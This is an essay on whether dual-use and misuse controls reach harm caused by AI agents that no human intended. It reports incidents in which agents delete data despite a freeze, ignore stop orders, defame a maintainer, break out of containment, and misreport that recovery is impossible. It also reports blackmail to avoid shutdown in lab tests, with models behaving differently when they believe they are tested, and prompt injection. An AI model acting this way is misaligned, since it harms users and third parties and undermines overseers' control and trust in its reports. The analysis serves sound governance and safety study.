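# Dual-use and misuse controls when no human intends the harm

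## What dual-use controls are and whom they watch

Dual-use controls are government rules that restrict goods, knowledge and research with both legitimate and harmful uses. Waterworks, for example, disinfect drinking water with chlorine and factories use it in bulk, but attackers have also released it as a weapon, as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the chemical weapons treaty, notes in *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons*. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?*, a blog post from the time of the OPCW's investigation into an attack on the Syrian town of Douma, defines chlorine as a chemical weapon when someone releases it as a method of warfare, as an act of terrorism or in any other act meant to harm or kill.

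Definitions of dual use vary in breadth. In *Conceptualizing dual use* (2024), the philosopher Martin Hähnel traces the term to export control, where European law still contrasts civil with military uses. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls on dual-use items, adds terrorism and weapons of mass destruction to the military side in *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR*. Research ethicists often apply the term more widely, to any research or technology that people can use for good or bad purposes. This wider sense suits AI better because much of the harm AI can do is not military.

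Misuse is harm that someone deliberately causes with a technology, whereas an accident is harm from a technology that neither its builders nor its users intended. Writers on AI do not always distinguish the two. For example, *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) counts a user's reliance on wrong medical advice from a language model as "misuse", though nobody in that case is hostile. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, uses the narrower sense, in which a user intentionally causes harm with an AI system against the developer's wishes.

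An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions towards a goal with little step-by-step direction. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a GPT-4-era OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, gives the example of a user who wants help with a chocolate cake. A chatbot supplies a recipe, while an AI agent works out the ingredients, finds the shops and has everything delivered. The operator is the person or organisation that sets an AI agent its task, and the developer is the organisation that trains the model the agent runs on. The white paper also places a deployer between the developer and the user. The deployer builds the product around the model, writes its standing instructions and connects it to the tools it uses to act. One company may fill several of these roles.

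### The regimes

Export controls cover goods, software and technology that leave a country. According to the summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, Regulation 2021/821 requires exporters to get authorisation for listed items such as lasers, navigation equipment and certain computers. Exporters must also tell the authorities the end user (who will finally have the item) and the end use (what it will be used for). Catch-all controls extend the authorisation requirement to unlisted items when, for instance, the buyer intends them for a biological weapon.

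The Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons. Its 189 member States, as counted by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention accept a parallel ban. Under both treaties, the general-purpose criterion defines a weapon by its purpose rather than by whether it appears on a list.

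Research oversight starts before there is anything to ship or stockpile. In July 2026, the United States Government's *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) barred federal funding for experiments that make pathogens or toxins more dangerous in ways that could seriously damage society. It replaced a series of policies dating back to 2012. The principal investigator, the senior researcher responsible for a funded project, has the first duty to recognise such work and must state in writing whether a proposal meets the definition.

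The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) covers non-State actors, whom treaties between States had largely missed. It requires every State to deny support to non-State actors that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to pass and enforce laws against them. The Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540 At a Glance* describes the gap the resolution filled as the risk of terrorists obtaining such weapons. The committee that monitors its implementation has a mandate until November 2032, according to UNODA's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*.

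### The model they share

These regimes differ in age and legal force, and a customs officer has little in common with a university review board. Most of their rules nevertheless rest on one chain of reasoning:

1. The capability does nothing by itself.
2. Harm needs a human decision.
3. Governments should therefore control the person, the purpose or the transfer.

Licensing officers focus on the transfer and its recipient. Under the weapons treaties, whether something is prohibited depends on its purpose, so OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* opens with a chemical that someone uses to cause intentional death or harm. Research oversight relies on a named scientist. Resolution 1540 covers individuals and entities acting without a State's lawful authority.

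Hähnel comes close to stating the first two steps. He writes that neither research results nor technologies can themselves be "perpetrators of misuse" unless humans allow it or deliberately put the technology to bad purposes. Someone who allows a machine to do harm has made a decision of a kind, but not a decision to harm, so a control designed to detect malice may miss them.

The model was reasonable for most items on the control lists. A machine tool that cuts turbine blades can also cut missile parts, but only after a machinist has loaded the design, clamped the metal and started the cut. The tool is heavy, few people can make one, and it tends to stay where the buyer installs it. An official who knows the buyer and the factory therefore knows most of what matters about the danger. The remaining risk is that the buyer lies or resells the tool, which questions about end use and end user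 are meant to catch.

Chemicals show why dual-use controls consider purpose. The chart in OPCW's *Guide to Schedules* (2018) links thiodiglycol, a solvent in some inks and dyes, to sulfur mustard, a weapon that blisters the skin and lungs. Banning the solvent would punish printers and dyers for what a few weapon-makers might do with it. A rule based on purpose lets printers and dyers keep using it, and also covers new poisons that aren't on any list yet. Chemicals can also injure people without anyone deciding to harm them, as when a tank leaks and people downwind choke. Weapons controls could leave such leaks to industrial safety law because the cloud thins as it spreads and that law applies whether or not there is a culprit.

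Published papers lead from capability to harm even less directly. Hähnel calls the danger of a publication indirect, in contrast to nuclear material, which is dangerous before it reaches the wrong hands. Other things have to go wrong before a paper causes harm, such as a careless review and then a malicious reader who uses the findings. The reader also needs materials and the practical skill that laboratories pass on by working together and seldom write down. The authorities have another chance to intervene at each of those points.

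AI fits the same model as long as it only adds to what a person can do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a study of ways in which AI might bring about catastrophe, has a formula for this:

*C*(user, effective) = *f*(*C*(user), *C*(AI), *X*)

A user's effective capability depends on their own capability, the AI's capability, and circumstances such as the task, the available tools and the restrictions on use. This relationship is not based on measured values, and AI help may even make a user worse at the task. What matters for dual use is that the harmful objective comes from the user and the AI faithfully carries out the user's instructions, so a government can stop the harm by stopping the user or blocking their access.

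Pathogens already fit the model badly. Guichet.lu's *Definition of dual-use items*, on the Luxembourg government's portal, lists a naturally occurring viral strain such as Ebola as an example, alongside computers and components for missiles. Unlike a computer, a virus that escapes from a laboratory spreads from host to host without anyone's decision, and the researcher who lost it may have had good intentions. Officials therefore distinguish biosafety, which means measures against unintentional exposure or release, from biosecurity, which means measures against theft, misuse and deliberate release. The bioethicist Michael Selgelid, whom Hähnel quotes, observed in 2016 that creating especially dangerous pathogens may carry high biosafety risks that are independent of any malevolent use and perhaps easier to measure.

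The American research policy of 2026 already relaxes the second step for biology. Its ban covers research that "has a substantial risk of achieving" one of the dangerous results, whether or not the investigator seeks it. The policy still relies on people, since an investigator must notice the risk, stop the work and report it. Unlike a virus, an AI agent looks for ways to complete a task, so its own choices come between the human decision and the harm.

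### Four test cases

How much that second chooser matters depends on what the humans around it wanted. Four cases cover the main possibilities.

In case 1, a malicious operator orders the harm. For example, a fraudster tells an AI agent to write to pensioners in the name of their bank and collect their passwords. The agent may do most of the work, but the fraudster sets the objective, and all three steps of the model hold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, classifies this as "malicious use" and treats AI-assisted scams, fraud and blackmail as well documented, though nobody has systematic figures on how common they are.

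In Case 2, a lawful operator's AI agent chooses a harmful means. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a paper on tracing AI agents to the people behind them, describes a customer-retention agent told to reduce churn, the rate at which customers cancel. Suppose the agent finds that fewer customers leave when it falsely tells them that cancelling costs a fee. The manager wanted loyal customers and never thought about fees. Shavit and colleagues give a milder example in which a user asks for the supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The loss there falls on the user operating the agent rather than on strangers like the misled customers.

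In case 3, an outsider redirects a lawful operator's AI agent. A family lets an AI agent sort its email. A stranger sends a message with hidden text that tells the agent to forward the family's bank statements, and the agent complies. Security researchers call this technique prompt injection. This time someone clearly intends harm, but that person is neither the operator nor the developer, and even the most careful vetting of the family would have found nothing. *Who Owns This Agent?* distinguishes the attacker, who is the proximate cause, from the operator's account, which remains responsible for the session.

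In Case 4, nobody directs the AI agent, which acts against instructions or after supervision has ended. For example, a shopkeeper tells an AI agent that restocks the shelves to buy nothing without approval, and it buys anyway. Or the shop closes, the owner forgets the account, and the agent keeps sending orders to suppliers for months with no one to pay for them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the extreme form of this case loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The forgotten account falls far short of that because its owner can still cancel the card.

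The borders between the cases are not sharp. If the manager in case 2 had written "never mislead a customer", the invented fee would violate instructions and the example would move to case 4, although the AI agent and the injured customers would be the same. Cases 1 and 4 can also happen together, when a fraudster's AI agent goes beyond its orders. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* likewise treats misuse and an AI system's departure from its intended goals as separate mechanisms that can coexist.

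Shavit and colleagues' categories match the first three cases fairly well. Abuse is when someone uses an AI agent for harmful purposes, failure is when the agent does its job badly or harmfully, and vulnerability is when an attacker can take it over. They would probably count case 4 as another failure, since they generally picture AI agents as pursuing goals set by humans. The Google DeepMind paper instead distinguishes misuse from misalignment by whether the human or the AI has the bad intent, because defences against bad human actors differ a good deal from defences against bad AI actors. But "bad intent" is a strong phrase for a program that has only learned that an invented fee helps retain customers.

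### The question in two parts

The everyday examples, such as a cancelled subscription, are too minor to involve weapons inspectors. But the same four patterns can arise when an AI agent can buy from a chemical supplier, run laboratory experiments or copy controlled software to a server abroad. Those cases concern export officials, treaty bodies and research review boards.

One question is whether the existing regimes cover cases 2 to 4. That depends on the concepts they use. An exporter can truthfully declare an end use that the AI agent later abandons. A laboratory can have a peaceful purpose while its AI agent pursues it by means the laboratory would have forbidden. It is not obvious who the principal investigator is for an experiment that no scientist chose, or whether an AI agent with no one behind it could be an "entity" under Resolution 1540.

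The other question is whether the regimes should reach those cases at all. People who favour adapting the old rules can point out that some human always builds, deploys or supervises the system. Shavit and colleagues want at least one human or legal entity to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an AI agent causes. In their cheesecake example, several parties could have prevented the purchase. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required approval, the user could have kept control of payments, and even the airline could have asked for a person's consent. But they concede that each party can blame the others, and that the one who ends up responsible may be one who could not reasonably have prevented the outcome.

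The cases a rule covers may also differ from the cases it should cover. A rule written with terrorists or weapon-makers in mind might cover case 2 through a broad phrase, even though product liability or safety regulation would be better suited to that case and do less damage to honest operators. Or it might miss case 4 entirely, in a field where no other law applies.

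## AI agents that cause harm without a malicious operator

Developers, journalists and victims have described real examples of all four test cases since the middle of 2025. For case 4, the examples show AI agents acting against instructions, but none of the incidents below involves an agent that kept doing harm after its owner had abandoned it. The harm so far has mostly been lost data, hijacked accounts and damaged reputations. Nobody has reported a weapon, a pathogen or an illegal export among the results, so these incidents are better evidence of how AI agents come to do harm than of how severe the harm could be.

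### A hacking campaign under human direction

Case 1, by contrast, had a malicious operator. In November 2025 the AI developer Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, including probing networks for weaknesses and sorting stolen data. People stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each attack.

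People did little of the work, but they picked the targets and approved the main steps. Removing them would have ended the campaign, as the older controls assume. The share of the work an AI agent does in an incident is therefore a poor guide to whether it had a malicious operator. Someone can order a theft or a software repair in two lines, and the agent may do as much work for either, using the same tools. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) cites cyber espionage in 2025 as an example of what attackers can do with general-purpose tools for running code, which programmers use every day.

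### Incidents nobody ordered

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library Matplotlib, rejected a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then researched him and published an 1,100-word blog post accusing him of bias and gatekeeping. Shambaugh investigated the incident on his blog, The Shamblog, where *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* includes a statement from the operator, who came forward anonymously.

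The operator told the agent, MJ Rathbun, to find and fix bugs in open-source scientific software and to blog about the work. MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program for AI agents. Its personality was set in a plain-English file, with instructions not to stand down when it was right and to champion free speech, but also not to be obnoxious. The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before it was published, and says they habitually sent very short replies such as "you respond, dont ask me".

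Activity records partly support this account. According to The Shamblog, the post appeared eight hours into a 59-hour stretch in which the AI agent worked at regular intervals day and night. Shambaugh puts the odds that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction at 75%. He gives 20% to the possibility that the operator ordered or approved the post, which would place the incident in case 1, and 5% to a human pretending to be an AI. Someone reading only the post could not have told whether the operator had ordered or approved it. If the agent did act without direction, the operator may have written a combative personality file, or the agent may have made the file combative itself, since the file invited it to make edits.

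Shambaugh limited the damage to his reputation by quickly publishing his own account, which took time and expertise that most targets would not have. No one took responsibility for the attack by name, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* lists both the operator and the underlying model as unidentified. The operator had rotated between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The operator left the agent running for six days after the post, and it became inactive after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down.

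Meta deployed an AI support assistant on Facebook and Instagram to handle customer service and account recovery. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) reports that, from 17 April 2026, hackers got the assistant to give them control of other people's Instagram accounts. The hijacked accounts included those of the retailer Sephora, a senior member of the US Space Force and the Obama White House. The hackers defaced some accounts with pro-Iranian messages and offered others for sale.

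The hackers in this case plainly meant harm, but Meta didn't. Because Meta had both built and deployed the assistant, it was easy to say which company should be held accountable. In its next quarterly report to US investors, Meta warned of prompt injection and other problems with AI agents but, as Allmendinger and colleagues point out, did not acknowledge that such a problem had already occurred.

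In the best-known example, from July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing a coding tool from Replit. He had declared a freeze, under which the tool was to change nothing without his approval. According to Fortune (2025), it still deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The tool then reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin restored it manually.

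Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion unacceptable and, as SFist (2025) reports, offered Lemkin a refund. Replit also separated test databases from live ones and began work on a planning-only mode. The tool had produced messages that read like a confession, mentioning panic and a catastrophic failure. Those messages are weak evidence of why it acted, because they came from the same model that had just been wrong about the recovery.

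In a second example, in February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told an OpenClaw AI agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent began deleting emails and ignored her messages to stop until she ran to the computer. Yue blamed herself and called it a rookie mistake. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) suggests that the instruction to wait was lost when the software condensed a very large inbox to fit the model's working memory. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general weakness in which routine summarising can discard a rule such as "confirm before acting", with no attacker involved.

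Lemkin and Yue were both operators harmed by their own AI agents, but other incidents affected people other than the operator. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) reports three that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October 2026. Anthropic's AI agents had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, submitted a federal form after being told not to, and exploited a flaw in a state website to get data without paying. Submitting the form belongs in case 4. Exploiting the website looks more like case 2, since the data may have been a legitimate goal, but the AI agent found an illegitimate way to get it.

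The developers' own systems have also attacked other organisations. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models broke out of containment and hacked other companies, and finds that it is legally unclear who is liable. A month later Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum. OpenAI had not disclosed this, according to MacDonald (2026), in *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

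Masad and Yue accepted responsibility voluntarily, but the anonymous operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Shambaugh, chose not to. A regulator that relied on people coming forward would have learned of the Replit deletion but might never have identified that operator.

### Laboratory tests

Researchers can seldom tell from an incident what an AI agent would have done under slightly different instructions. They can vary the instructions in an experiment, but the setting is then artificial.

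Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), which shaped much of the discussion, placed 16 models from several developers in simulated companies, gave them harmless business goals and let them read and send company email. It then added a threat to replace the model, a conflict between the model's goal and the company's new direction, or both. In the best-known scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon.

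Many models resorted to blackmail, including Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Nobody had asked for blackmail, so these runs resemble case 2. In a variant, the researchers added explicit instructions against such conduct, which moves the runs into case 4. The models then resorted to blackmail less often, but still did so in some runs.

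The researchers had placed the damaging secret next to the threat and left the model few other ways to protect its goal, so those percentages don't estimate how often AI agents blackmail people in ordinary office use. Some models also seem to have detected that the situation was staged. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of runs when it stated in its reasoning that the scenario was real, against 6.5% when it stated that it was being tested. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such behaviour in real use. All of these models are now old, and the study is mainly valuable for showing that a harmless goal and an obstacle to it could be enough to lead a model to cause harm.

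Tests in 2026 resembled ordinary work more closely. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, found that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took actions nobody had authorised. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an agent that tried to trick a person into running malicious code. In October, researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon reported that AI agents exceeded the authority their users had granted in 19.2% of thousands of runs, according to SmarterArticles.

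Older benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, give a rough figure for each of the other cases. Li and colleagues collect several:

- On AgentHarm, which covers case 1, GPT-4o completed 48 to 55% of the harmful tasks that users requested.
- On InjecAgent, which covers case 3, GPT-4 was vulnerable to instructions planted in its data 24 to 47% of the time.
- ToolEmu covers harmless requests that go wrong in the execution, which is partly case 2 and partly plain error. Even the safest AI agent tested had failures 23.9% of the time, and 68.8% of the failures that the test identified held up as real-world risks.

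Ranking the cases by these percentages would be a mistake, because each benchmark has its own tasks and its own definition of failure. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four benchmarks and compared the rankings. Agreement, measured by Kendall's *W*, was 0.10, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). A model that looks safe on one benchmark may look unsafe on another, so if a government made a licence depend on a single test, its choice of test would partly determine which models qualified.

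The same survey covers 40 benchmarks and finds that they concentrate more on outside pressure, such as a malicious user or a planted instruction, than on risks that arise within the AI agent. Cases 1 and 3 are therefore better studied than cases 2 and 4, which the older controls are most likely to miss.

### What AI agents can act upon

A model prone to overstepping can do little damage if it can only write text. Stein distinguishes the model, which determines the tendency to misbehave, from the available tools, which determine whether harmful action can follow. To find out what tools exist, he collected 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI agents to other software.

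The study sorts tools by what they let an AI agent do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the model, such as by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone. Over the 16 months, the share of use that went to action tools rose from 27% to 65%. General-purpose tools, which let an AI agent operate a whole browser or computer, accounted for much of the rise.

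Most of this activity has little to do with weapons. Software development accounts for 67% of the tools and 90% of downloads. Stein also rates the stakes of each tool by the occupation it supports, using a US government database that scores how much a worker's decisions matter. Most action tools support medium-stakes tasks, such as editing files. Financial transactions are the main high-stakes area that is growing fast, and some tools already let AI agents trade or send cryptocurrency.

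The concentration on software offers limited reassurance, because a browser tool can fill in an order form at a chemical supplier as easily as at a bookshop, and a count of specialised laboratory tools would miss that route. Stein measures use by downloads, which he could obtain for 3,854 servers offering 42,498 of the tools. These figures may overstate use by AI agents, since a download doesn't prove that an agent ever called the tool. They also exclude private tools inside companies.

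### How common the cases are

Allmendinger and colleagues compiled the largest count of incidents by merging three public databases, which together cover 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. Malicious use makes up 3,828 of them (43%). Safety problems, failures and limitations of the AI system make up 13%. The rest are harms such as discrimination, loss of privacy and false information.

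The study focuses on a subset of 1,901 incidents that the researchers could match to the financial filings of companies listed in the United States. In that subset, system failures (30%) are more common than malicious use (8%), the reverse of the full set. Matching leaves out many malicious incidents because the records for 1,706 of them name no company that provided or deployed the system. The full set is therefore the better guide to how often people misuse AI, while the subset shows the mix of incidents that involve an identifiable company.

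| Type of incident | All 9,001 | Matched 1,901 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 43% | 8% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 13% | 30% |

Neither column gives a count of the four test cases. The failure category includes an AI agent that deletes files, but also a car that crashes under driver assistance. The hijacking of Meta's assistant goes under security, outside both rows. The researchers' coding scheme also makes a more useful distinction between harm during intended use and harm through misuse and, for misuse, records whether the deployer, a user or an outsider was responsible. The paper gives no totals for these labels, but someone could count them in the dataset the researchers have released.

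Cases 2 to 4 probably account for a small fraction of recorded incidents, far less than deliberate misuse and less than ordinary error. AI agents were rare for most of the decade that the databases cover, and many of the incidents classed as failures don't involve them.

Surveys of companies give a very different impression. In a report by the security firm Salt Security, cited by Cross, 49.8% of respondents had confirmed or suspected an unauthorised action by an AI agent in the past year. *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026) reports a similar share among British firms, with effects on the business or its customers. Salt Security sells protection, so it has a reason to want a high number, and its figure includes suspected actions that may not have happened. But the surveys and the 19.2% from the laboratory can both be roughly right if AI agents overstep often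 and the results are usually too small or too embarrassing to become public.

Incident databases are poorly suited to recording such events. They depend on press coverage, which favours large companies and the English-speaking world. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 matched incidents. European law requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. The newest kinds of harm are the most undercounted because incidents take time to enter the databases. Where Allmendinger and colleagues know both dates, the database entry is typically dated 117 days after the harm began.

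The researchers excluded news reports in which no harm had occurred, so the 9,001 do not include near misses. An AI agent that tried to order a dangerous chemical and failed because the supplier asked for a licence would not appear, for example. Export officials and biosafety boards would find a record of that attempt more useful than another report of a deleted database.

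## The dual-use dilemma and the wrongdoer it presupposes

A scientist whose honest work could help somebody else build a weapon faces what ethicists call the dual-use dilemma. Miller and Selgelid (2007), in *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, say the dilemma arises because the same research can sometimes serve both good and harmful purposes. The researcher then has reasons both for and against doing the work.

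Their main example is a 2001 study. Australian scientists wanted to control mouse plagues with a virus that would make mice infertile. They accidentally created a strain of mousepox so virulent that it killed even vaccinated mice, and they published the result. Mousepox does not infect people, but smallpox is a close relative, and terrorists might use the finding to make vaccine-resistant smallpox. They would first have to obtain smallpox, which officially exists in only two laboratories.

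For Miller and Selgelid, the dilemma arises "because of the potential actions of others", such as outsiders who steal a pathogen or governments that turn the results into weapons, and not because of the accident with the mice. The researcher typically means only good. They distinguish original users, who use the research as the researchers intended, from secondary users, who use it for something else.

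Miller later made the dependence on a wrongdoer explicit. In Rappert and Selgelid's essay collection *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013), he excludes the Chernobyl nuclear disaster from dual use because it had "no secondary evil user", even though such accidents may involve negligence. Other contributors count negligent use as well as malicious use. Hähnel goes further by including "high-order" risks, which include unintended harm arising from the technology itself, and gives large language models as an example. But his proposed assessment still involves identifying the abusing actor and whoever has the malicious interest.

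Case 2, in which an AI agent invents a cancellation fee to keep customers, is not a dual-use problem under Miller's definition, because the manager is the original user and there is no secondary user.

### Putting numbers on the dilemma

The philosopher Thomas Douglas gives a sharper definition. According to Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, the problem arises when three things are true:

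1. Someone must choose whether to pursue a project or policy that is likely to create scientific knowledge or spread it.
2. People could use that knowledge in morally desirable and morally undesirable ways.
3. The risk of misuse is serious enough that it is unclear whether the person may go ahead.

The dual-use dilemma applies to journal editors and governments as well as scientists. "Misuse" here means any morally undesirable use, which is broader than deliberate harm but still requires a user.

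An earlier chapter, Douglas's *An Expected-Value Approach to the Dual-Use Problem*, examines a method in which the scientist multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an option by its probability, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. In Douglas's invented example, a bird flu project has a 50% chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives and a 5% chance of leading to a terrorist attack that kills 100,000 people. The expected gain is 2,500 lives and the expected loss is 5,000, so by this method the scientist should not go ahead, even though there would probably be no attack.

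Splitting the probability of an attack into two parts makes the wrongdoer's role easier to see:

*EV* = *B* − *P*(obtain) × *P*(use) × *H*

*B* is the expected benefit, *P*(obtain) is the probability that a wrongdoer obtains the result, *P*(use) is the probability that a wrongdoer who has it will use it, and *H* is the harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the first probability is 50% and the second is 10%:

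2,500 − 0.5 × 0.1 × 100,000 = −2,500

If the laboratory keeps the crucial details secret and so cuts the chance that a wrongdoer obtains them to 10%, the total rises to +1,500 and the project becomes worthwhile. Licences and background checks also make it harder for a wrongdoer to get the result, and the threat of punishment makes a wrongdoer less likely to use it.

Now suppose that honest scientists give the project to an AI agent, and that the only danger is that the AI agent starts the harm itself. A single probability, *q*, replaces both wrongdoer terms:

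*EV* = *B* − *q* × *H*

With the same benefit and harm, the project is worthwhile only if *q* is below 2.5%. Secrecy and background checks, which made the project worthwhile before, no longer help, because everyone with access is already honest. The risk now depends on how the developer trained the model, what the operator lets the AI agent do, and how often it runs.

If the AI agent has a one in 10,000 chance of starting the harm in each task, and the tasks are independent, the chance that it does so at least once in 500 tasks is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The total is then about −2,400. With 250 tasks the project would roughly break even. Honest users, who added nothing to the risk in the original calculation, now create all of it by giving the AI agent work. More work may still be worthwhile if each task also brings a benefit. The tasks may also not be independent, since copies of one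 model share its flaws and could fail in many places at once.

In one respect, *q* is easier to estimate than the chance of an attack. *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons* points out that it is hard to know how a piece of knowledge may be misused without extraordinary insight into the minds of those who would misuse it. But a developer can run an AI agent many times and count its failures. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 runs without a failure. Even then, the result would hold only if the agent behaved in real use as it did in the tests, and Anthropic's blackmail experiments give reason to doubt that it would.

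Reviewers may also leave *q* out. In Rappert and Selgelid's collection, the psychologist Michael Smithson describes a classic experiment in which people judged why a car would not start. They rated a cause as more probable when it was listed by name than when it fell under a catch-all category. A review form that lists theft, terrorism and hostile governments could lead a board to underrate harm that an AI agent starts, because that harm would come under "other".

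Case 3 still has a wrongdoer, but the first step is easier because the stranger who hides instructions in an email only has to get a message to the family's AI agent, without obtaining the agent itself.

None of this is a problem for the expected-value approach itself. Miller and Selgelid themselves measure danger as the probability of an "untoward outcome" multiplied by its disvalue, in a passage quoted in *Dual-use decision making* (Evans 2015). That formula works whether or not anyone is to blame, so anyone adapting the old framework can keep the formula and change what they estimate.

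### How a wrongdoer reduces the maker's responsibility

In an expected-value calculation, 100,000 deaths from an attack count the same as 100,000 deaths from a leak, but many people would judge the scientist less harshly for the attack. Douglas lists three possible reasons to discount deaths from an attack: the scientist merely allows the harm, foresees it without intending it, and could bring it about only through someone else's later immoral act. On this view, the scientist is at most an accomplice.

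Douglas takes no position on whether the discount is justified but shows that the formula can include it as a weight on the harm. Suppose someone gives deaths caused by a terrorist 40% of their full weight, another invented number. The expected loss in the bird flu example falls from 5,000 to 2,000, and the total changes from −2,500 to +500, so the scientist may go ahead. If the same deaths were equally likely but involved no wrongdoer, part of the discount would disappear and the project could become impermissible again. Some of the discount might remain, since the scientist still wouldn't intend the deaths.

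Douglas compares scientists with arms manufacturers, who sometimes argue that they neither intend nor directly cause the misuse of their weapons. That may weaken their duty to consider what buyers will do, but most people think they still have one.

The philosopher Suzanne Uniacke, in the 2013 collection, applies the doctrine of double effect to the question. Under this principle, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, a person may sometimes cause a foreseen harm that it would be wrong to intend. The act must be acceptable in itself, the harm must be neither the aim nor the means to it, and the good must be important enough to justify the harm. In her example, a driver whose brakes have failed swerves to avoid children on a crossing and hits a pedestrian instead.

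Uniacke argues that dual-use research is not a typical case of double effect, because the harm is indirect, depends on another person and often has an unknown probability. But the doctrine has never freed people from answering for harm they foresee. She holds that we are accountable for what another person does if we can reasonably foresee it and provide the means or opportunity. For instance, a bartender can be almost certain that some customer will eventually drive home drunk. Because the bartender supplied the drinks, they have a stronger duty than a bystander to prevent the harm.

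Miller reaches a similar conclusion by considering what people do together. His "no means to harm" principle forbids foreseeably giving others the means to do great harm intentionally. He accepts that when someone else directly causes the harm, the scientists may have less responsibility, though not necessarily none. If five men each stab a sixth and he dies, each is fully responsible, even if no single wound was necessary or sufficient to kill him. In a very large project that lasts many years, each contributor may have only a small share of the responsibility, or none if the harm was improbable, far in the future and dependent on the choices of many other people.

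### Case 2 without a wrongdoer

As written, Miller's principle does not apply to the invented cancellation fee, because the company gave nobody the means to do harm intentionally. But Miller derives it from the more basic principle of doing no harm, which applies to the company directly.

Uniacke's conditions also apply if an AI agent can take the place of the other person. The company supplied the means when it let the AI agent write to customers. The manager did not foresee the harm, but the condition is about what the company could reasonably have foreseen. By late 2026, there were enough reports of AI agents overstepping their instructions to make some kind of dishonesty foreseeable, even if that particular lie was not.

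The company might reply that the AI agent chose to lie, just as a terrorist chooses to attack. That choice would reduce the company's responsibility only if the AI agent could deserve blame. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes moral agents, which have responsibilities, from "agents" in the software engineer's sense, for which the question of responsibility does not arise. If the AI agent is only the second kind, its choice doesn't excuse the company, just as a faulty boiler doesn't excuse a landlord who never had it inspected. Oddly, the company would then have a better excuse if a fraudster had ordered the lie, even if the harm and its probability were the same.

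However, boilers fail in ways engineers know how to look for, while an AI agent may find a harmful method nobody had thought to test for. If nobody could have foreseen the method, it may seem unfair to hold anyone responsible for the harm.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), turned this worry into a general argument about machines that learn. It runs roughly as follows, with the fourth step added because the conclusion needs it:

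1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour.
2. Neither the maker nor the operator of a learning machine can, even in principle, predict what it will do.
3. Neither of them is therefore responsible for what it does.
4. The machine cannot be responsible either.
5. Therefore nobody is responsible.

Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

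Responsibility requires less foresight than Matthias's argument implies. Dog owners can't predict a particular bite, but they know that dogs bite, and we hold them responsible for letting a dangerous dog off the lead. Similarly, developers may not be able to predict what an AI agent will do in a given run, but they can often measure how frequently it exceeds its authority. Matthias's argument is stronger for kinds of harm that no test or incident has suggested.

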